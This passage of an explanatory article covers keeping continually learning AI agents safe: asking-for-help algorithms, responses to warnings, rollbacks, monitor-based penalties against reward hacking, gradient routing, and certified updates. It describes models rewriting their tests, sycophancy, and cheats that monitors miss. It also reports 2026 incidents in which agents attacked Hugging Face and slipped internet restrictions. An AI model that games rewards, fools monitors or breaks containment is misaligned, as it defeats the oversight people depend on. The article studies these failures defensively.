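The aim is for regret to approach zero as $T$ grows, while the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds. An agent with zero regret is as safe as its mentor, so it may still act carelessly if the mentor does.

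The agent also needs some basis for applying old advice to new situations. The researchers assume *local generalization*, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Formally, if $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$, then

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert,$$

where $\lVert x-x'\rVert$ is the distance between the situations and $L$ limits how quickly the advice can become worse.

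Even with a mentor and this assumption, success is impossible in general. The proof divides the possible situations into many narrow strips, each with its own correct action, so advice about one strip is no help with the others. Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 strips, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It then has no advice for at least 9,000 strips and guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds. With $L = 1$, each wrong guess carries an average risk of one in 40,000, so the agent's chance of surviving all of them is about one in 77,000, whereas the mentor would have been certain to survive.

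Asking 10,000 questions would prevent the agent's failure in this example. But if the share of rounds in which it asks a question shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, some finer set of strips will always make it fail. Its worst-case regret then approaches 1, the highest possible value.

The guarantee therefore needs a limit on how complicated the mentor's behaviour can be. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor follows some policy from a known set, and that the set is simple enough to learn in ordinary online learning, where no mistake is catastrophic. (Technically, the set must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension combined with situations that aren't too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of actions the policies can produce.)

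Their algorithm then works as follows:

1. Give every candidate policy a weight, and lower the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers.
2. In a small, random share of rounds, ask the mentor in order to keep the weights up to date.
3. In other rounds, pick a policy at random according to the weights and see which action it recommends.
4. Take that action if the mentor has already recommended it in a sufficiently similar situation, and otherwise ask for help.

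The weights limit how often the agent makes mistakes, and the final check limits how harmful each mistake can be. If a situation consists of $n$ numbers, the regret shrinks roughly like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions grows roughly like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. The regret and the share of rounds with questions both fall toward zero, but this can take a very long time. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a million rounds with $n = 1$ give a regret of 0.01 and questions in 10% of rounds. With $n = 10$, which is far fewer numbers than it would take to describe a conversation, the regret is 0.52 and the agent asks in 72% of rounds.

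This first result covers only avoiding catastrophe, which an agent could do without achieving anything useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends it to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some actions permanently close off good options and nobody resets the world after a mistake. Under similar assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the fraction of steps on which it asks for help still goes to zero.

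In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act, which always gives a reward of zero. Acting gives a reward of at most 1, with no limit on the possible loss. They assume that acting is worthwhile in one fully familiar situation, and that the reward can't fall faster than a fixed rate as situations become less familiar. The agent needs to be cautious, because always acting in the first round can lead to infinite expected regret if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough. Even a cautious agent can fail if it meets only very unfamiliar situations, since it can't safely find out whether acting is worthwhile. When situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a cautious agent can succeed by exploring only within a limited distance of the familiar situation, where any loss is bounded. Situations wouldn't be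 drawn this way in a shop whose customers adapt to the agent.

In practice, the hard part is recognising an unfamiliar situation. Plaut acknowledges that the mentor algorithm needs perfect measurements of similarity and is not intended for deployment. He also describes experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learned to run to the right because the coin was always there during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it. They tested several ways of deciding when the agent should ask for help, and some sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random. A simple rule, asking when the agent's preferred action had a low probability, was among the best but only moderately successful.

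Robots can learn which situations to avoid if the damage is repairable. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) trained simulated robots to detect states they couldn't escape alone, such as having pushed an object off the table, and to request help when they entered one. The robots needed less training data and fewer interventions than with existing methods. A human could always put the object back, but no one could undo the leak of a database.

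The shop could give its agent a similar rule, requiring it to consult a colleague before any unfamiliar request that involves customer data. But customers may give fewer stars when they have to wait for a human, and the nightly updates would then teach the agent to stop asking. To prevent this, the shop would have to enforce the rule outside the agent, where training on the ratings can't change it.

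## What should be done once a warning appears?

Suppose the refund alarm sounds a few hours before the next update is due. The cheapest response is to skip that update while somebody reads the flagged conversations to check whether the alarm is false. Let $C$ be the cost of the lost improvement and $L$ the damage that skipping would prevent if the fault is real. Skipping is worthwhile when the probability of a real fault is above $C/L$, so more expensive responses need stronger evidence. With a cost of €100 and possible damage of €1,000, the threshold is 10%.

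Pausing training only keeps the agent from getting worse. If it gives unjustified refunds in 2% of its 1,000 nightly conversations, it will give about 20 more the next night. The shop also needs to limit the harm, either by sending refund requests to its staff or by switching to a fallback policy it has kept ready, as Behdin and colleagues recommend. It can't easily calculate when to stop training for good, because the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues requires a known upper bound on how far the star ratings diverge from what the shop wants.

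| Response | Main cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect flagged conversations | Staff time, and more harm while they read | The behaviour itself |
| Pause learning | Lost improvement | Harm that the current agent already does |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | Useful things learned since then | The flawed reward, the stored notes and changes in the world |
| Repair the reward | Time to find the flaw, and a risk of adding new ones | Abilities and habits the agent already has |
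| Discard suspect data | Good examples lost along with bad ones | Bad examples that the filter missed |
| Penalise flagged behaviour | Lower reward for honest answers flagged by mistake | Tricks that the monitor misses |

The right response also depends on the kind of failure. If the agent stopped checking identities for lack of practice, restoring an earlier checkpoint or training on some practice cases may be enough, provided customers don't mind the check. A refund trick will come back as long as it earns extra stars. If the agent is harming the courier's drivers, restoring an older checkpoint may help for a while, but nobody will know whether it worked without measuring that harm.

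### When a rollback fails

Restoring a checkpoint can be quick. OpenAI took about a day to replace the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. But a rollback restores only the agent, and three other things may have changed in the meantime.

The first thing a rollback can't restore is the world outside the agent. Behdin and colleagues describe an agent's environment as a function $e(h, a)$, where $h$ is everything that has happened so far and $a$ is the next action. The history only grows, so the agent can never return to the situation in which its developers tested it. Suppose the shop's old checkpoint approves 5% of false claims. With ten false claims a night, it makes one bad refund every two nights on average. If word has spread that the shop pays without checking, and 100 false claims now arrive each night, the same checkpoint will approve about five of them. A rollback also can't bring back a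 laptop that has gone to a thief.

The agent's memory may have changed as well. If engineers restore last month's weights but leave the note "refunds get five stars", the old model will read it and may act on it. They could also restore the notes to the same date, but would then lose useful ones added since, such as a customer's new address. With a log of which session wrote each note, they could delete only the suspect ones. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in agents that plan by predicting the results of their actions, in which errors in memory or feedback can persist through updates.

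Finally, the chosen checkpoint may already contain the fault. In the earlier calculation, the refund trick reached 2% of conversations on night 93. The checkpoint from a week before would already use it in about 0.8% of them. If the reward stayed the same, the trick would be back at 2% seven nights after the rollback. Going back to the first night would delay that by 93 nights but discard three months of learning.

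The shop therefore has to repair the reward before it resumes training, and should keep the suspect conversations out of the new training data. Even then, the agent may still be able to exploit the old flaw. In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, hacking returned within 22 steps when the flawed reward came back.

### Penalise flagged answers or leave them out?

If engineers can't find the flaw in the reward, or can't stop training while they look for it, they can use a monitor to intervene in each update. The monitor can trigger a *penalty*, which lowers the reward of a flagged answer, or *screening*, which leaves the answer out of the update. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (November 2026) compares the two.

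The researchers trained Qwen3 4B in three environments, with ten runs for each setup:

- **Programming:** The model solved programming problems but could replace the function that tested its solution.
- **Medical advice:** It earned 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a wrong diagnosis that the patient had suggested.
- **Biographies:** The reward gave the number of facts twice as much weight as their accuracy, so the model could gain by inventing facts.

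In the programming environment, every run without a monitor ended in hacking, which usually meant that hacks outnumbered correct answers. The researchers first added a penalty triggered by a probe on the model's activations or by a larger language model acting as a judge. With both monitors set to a false alarm rate of about 5%, most runs still ended in hacking.

To study the effect of accuracy separately, they simulated monitors by flipping a random share of the true labels. Simulated monitors that were 90% and 70% accurate did at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training.

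The rewards help to explain how much accuracy a penalty needs. A program that runs earns 0.5, passing the tests earns another 3, and a flag costs 3. If the monitor is right with probability $a$ and an honest attempt succeeds with probability $s$, the average rewards are

$$\text{hack: } 3.5 - 3a, \qquad \text{honest attempt: } 0.5 + 3s - 3(1-a).$$

Honest work earns a higher average reward than hacking when $a > 1 - s/2$, where $a$ is the monitor's accuracy and $s$ is the share of problems the model solves. The model was solving about 35% of problems when hacking typically broke out, so the monitor had to be right more than 82.5% of the time. At 90% accuracy, an honest attempt earns 1.25 on average and a hack earns 0.8, but at 70% accuracy, an honest attempt earns 0.65 and a hack earns 1.4.

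This calculation assumes that the monitor's mistakes are random, but real monitors' mistakes aren't. Training against a monitor can also make it less informative. Accuracy measured before training was therefore a poor guide to which monitor would work. Two judges scored 85% and 86% on the same test, but the models then trained with them solved 19.4% and 12.7% of new problems, respectively.

Stronger penalties suppressed hacking more reliably, but 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers when the researchers made the penalty proportional to the probe's score and doubled the penalty's weight.

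Screening keeps the monitor's verdict out of the reward, but it can fail even with perfect labels. Hacking still occurred in four of ten runs when the researchers removed every true hack from the updates. They counted a program as a hack only if it replaced the test and would have failed the real one. Correct programs that also replaced the test stayed in the data and earned full reward, so replacing the test became more common. The shop would have the same problem if it removed only unjustified refunds from the updates, because justified refunds that the agent granted without checking would still teach it not to check.

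Easier problems helped even without a monitor. Raising the share of training problems the model could solve at the start from 20% to 49% cut the share of runs that ended in hacking from 100% to 60% and delayed hacking by about 70 steps on average. Training for twice as long barely changed this result. One likely reason easier problems help is that GRPO reinforces answers that score above their group's average, and honest successes raise that average. A successful hack earned a reward of 3.5, which is 2.4 above the average when 20% of honest attempts succeed but only about 1.5 above it when 49% do.

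The researchers then applied these lessons to the other two environments. They used easier tasks, set the monitors to flag more answers, and either chose a more capable judge or used the probe for screening. In the medical environment, hacking fell by 22.4 percentage points with the probe and 23.2 with the judge, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. Performance dropped by 1.2 points with the probe and not at all with the judge. In the biography environment, the judge cut hacking by 86.2 points, but the probe cut it by only 9.

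More sensitive monitors discard more good data. At the setting used in the improved medical experiment, the probe caught 75% of sycophantic answers in a test set but also flagged 48% of the honest ones, which screening would discard. The study also used one small model and loopholes the researchers already knew about, so a production system with several unknown flaws may be harder to protect.

### Confining a bad habit to removable weights

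A monitor's flags can also determine which weights an answer updates. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (October 2026), Ward, Hu and colleagues freeze a model's existing weights and add two sets of new neurons, called *retain* and *forget*. Ordinary answers update both sets, while flagged answers update only the forget set, at double strength. After training, the developers delete the forget set and deploy the rest of the model.

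If $U$ and $F$ are the contributions of unflagged and flagged answers to an update, the two sets receive

$$g_{\text{retain}} = U + A, \qquad g_{\text{forget}} = U + 2F.$$

The term $A$ comes from separate *anchor* tasks, which the model does with only the retain set switched on. These tasks train it to work without the neurons it will later lose. The monitor never changes the reward, so the model gets no extra reward for avoiding a flag.

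In the main experiment, Qwen3 8B had to combine given numbers to reach a target and return the answer as a short program. The model could cheat in three ways, and the monitor could detect only one. With a reward penalty, the model stopped using that method but cheated in another way on about 26% of attempts. A developer who trusted the monitor might have concluded that the cheating had stopped.

With gradient routing, the model used the recognised cheating method on up to 38% of attempts during training. After the researchers deleted the forget set, all three kinds of cheating fell to nearly zero. In a version of the task that allowed no cheating, the share of problems the model solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the researchers instead trained both sets on everything and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time.

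Surprisingly, deleting the forget set also dealt with cheats that the monitor couldn't recognise. In this experiment, those cheats never became common. The model was already earning full reward from the recognised method, so it had little to gain from finding another. Ward and colleagues suggest that the forget set can also absorb some of what the model learns from unflagged cheating, but they consider their evidence for this weak.

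They also trained Qwen3 32B on recorded programming sessions. Half of the sessions contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labeled. When told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the trained model never did, while a model trained on perfectly cleaned data cheated on about 30% of them. But they trained only one model per method, and most methods had similarly low cheating rates when the models were not told to cheat.

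Models trained with routing sometimes did worse on the intended task than models trained with a penalty. Useful skills can end up in the forget set, and a model that only cheats during training never practises the real task. In two of six small test environments, performance fell almost to zero without the anchor updates. The researchers also chose environments where penalties would fail, so the results don't show how often routing would work better.

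The forget set stays switched on while the model learns, so the shop's customers would be talking to the version that gives unjustified refunds. Routing is therefore better suited to training with simulated customers. The shop would also have to set up routing before the model learned the trick, or start again from a checkpoint saved before then.

### Testing an update before everyone gets it

The shop could avoid some of these repairs by deploying each new checkpoint only after it passes the retention tests. Engineers should compare its score with the best past score instead of the previous night's. If each update is allowed to lose one percentage point relative to the one before, 30 updates can all pass and together lose 30 points.

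The new checkpoint would then handle 5% of the 1,000 nightly conversations, and the old one would handle the rest. That gives 50 trial conversations a night, which is as many as the staff can check. If the new checkpoint failed 3% of the time, there would be about 1.5 failures a night, compared with 30 if it served every customer.

A small trial takes time, though, because one night of checks isn't enough to reliably distinguish a 3% failure rate from the usual 1%. Over ten nights, the staff would check 500 conversations and expect five failures at the usual rate and 15 at the higher one. If they rejected any checkpoint with ten or more failures, they would catch about 93% of the bad ones and reject about 3% of the good ones. But an agent that updates every night would be ten updates ahead by then. The shop would have to release updates less often, check more conversations each night, or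 accept a weaker test.

Dividing customers at random also works badly when one customer's treatment affects other customers. At Lyft, for example, sending a driver to one rider changes which drivers are available to everyone else. According to Behdin and colleagues, the company ran extensive *switchback* experiments, which alternate between two policies over time, before it released its learning algorithm worldwide. The shop might need similar experiments if customers who get easy refunds tell their friends.

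### Updates with a mathematical guarantee

A trial measures one checkpoint at a time. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, instead calculate in advance a region of weight settings that all preserve an old ability. Let $\phi(\theta, x, y)$ be 1 if a model with weights $\theta$ gets case $x$ wrong, where $y$ is the right answer, and 0 if it gets the case right. They look for a region $T$ around the current weights such that

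$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(\theta', x, y)] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \theta' \in T.$$

Engineers can then train in any way they like. If an update lands outside the region, software moves it back inside.

Suppose the shop's agent checks a customer's identity whenever $2w_1 - w_2$ is positive, and both weights are currently 1. If each weight can move by up to $r$, the lowest possible value of this expression is $2(1-r) - (1+r) = 1 - 3r$. With $r = 0.3$, this is 0.1, so the agent will still check identity after any update that keeps both weights between 0.7 and 1.3. For a neural network, the method passes such ranges through the network layer by layer and searches for the largest region it can certify.

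The shop has only a sample of test cases, so the guarantee also needs a safety margin. With $N$ independent cases and confidence $1-\beta$, the margin for an error rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10%, the shop would need a calculated worst case of at most 6.1% on the sample. With 50 cases the margin is 17.3 points, so the shop couldn't guarantee an error rate below 17.3% even if the calculated worst case on the sample were 0%.

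The guarantee covers average performance on a specified old task. It holds for every weight setting in the region, at the stated confidence, as long as future cases come from the same distribution as the test cases. It doesn't cover the new task, any individual case, or an ability that nobody specified. Because it covers only the average, an agent could meet it and still fail every request made in Welsh.

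The calculated ranges also become too conservative in deep networks, which can leave the early layers almost frozen. In experiments with large language models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues kept the models fixed and certified only a final linear layer that classified texts, for example as hate speech. They have not certified an agent that holds conversations and issues refunds.

The limits can also prevent useful learning. In one test with handwritten digits, a small network reached only 20% accuracy on its second task when the region was computed without regard to that task. Using sample data from the second task to choose which weights could move raised accuracy to 73%. A shop that can predict next month's questions could do the same, but not for questions it doesn't expect.

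### Should a deployed agent keep learning?

Behdin and colleagues argue that freezing an agent is not a safe alternative. They say a fixed policy goes out of date because the agent's own actions change the world, the world also changes by itself, the owners' goals change, and new situations appear. For example, a refund agent frozen last year would not have learned from this year's fraud. In their simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a fixed policy failed as friction increased, while a learning agent adapted.

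They also point to commercial results. Cursor's Tab made 21% fewer suggestions after online training, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Lyft's algorithm added more than $30 million a year in revenue. These figures show that continual learning can be useful, but acceptance rates and revenue are only proxies.

The argument for caution is that safety tests apply to a particular version of an agent. Before a release, developers can test a model in thousands of simulated situations. If the model then changes without limit in use, the results apply less and less to the agent that customers are using. Retesting would help, but an agent updated every five hours produces about 1,750 checkpoints a year. To test an agent with months of memories realistically, developers would also need months of realistic memories to load into it.

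On this view, updates should be *bounded*, so the agent stays close to a version developers have tested, and *legible*, so people can read what it has learned. Text notes are easier to read and delete than changes to millions of weights. But agents that share notes can spread a bad one quickly, and some skills may be hard to write down.

Both sides accept that agents need updates and monitoring, but they disagree about who should control the updates. Behdin and colleagues want the agent to decide when and how to learn, without waiting for people to intervene. In a bounded system, a change must pass an outside check before it takes effect. Their argument for agent control covers only deployments with a trustworthy feedback signal. The shop's stars are not trustworthy, so the case for outside control is stronger there. For a robot that can measure its own wear accurately, continual learning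 may well be safer.

### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI found that a group of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. On August 18, it announced that for two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

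OpenAI paused again in September. On September 20, an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents during the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and it had apparently not announced a restart by early October.

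These pauses came in response to behaviour that had already occurred, not to an early indicator. OpenAI has since called for *safety cases* before frontier training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. For an agent that keeps learning, the safety case would have to show that an alarm will sound early enough for the planned response to work.

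The shop couldn't yet make that case for its refunds, because with 50 checks a night its alarm would sound only after onset. It would first have to check many more conversations or require staff approval for refunds.
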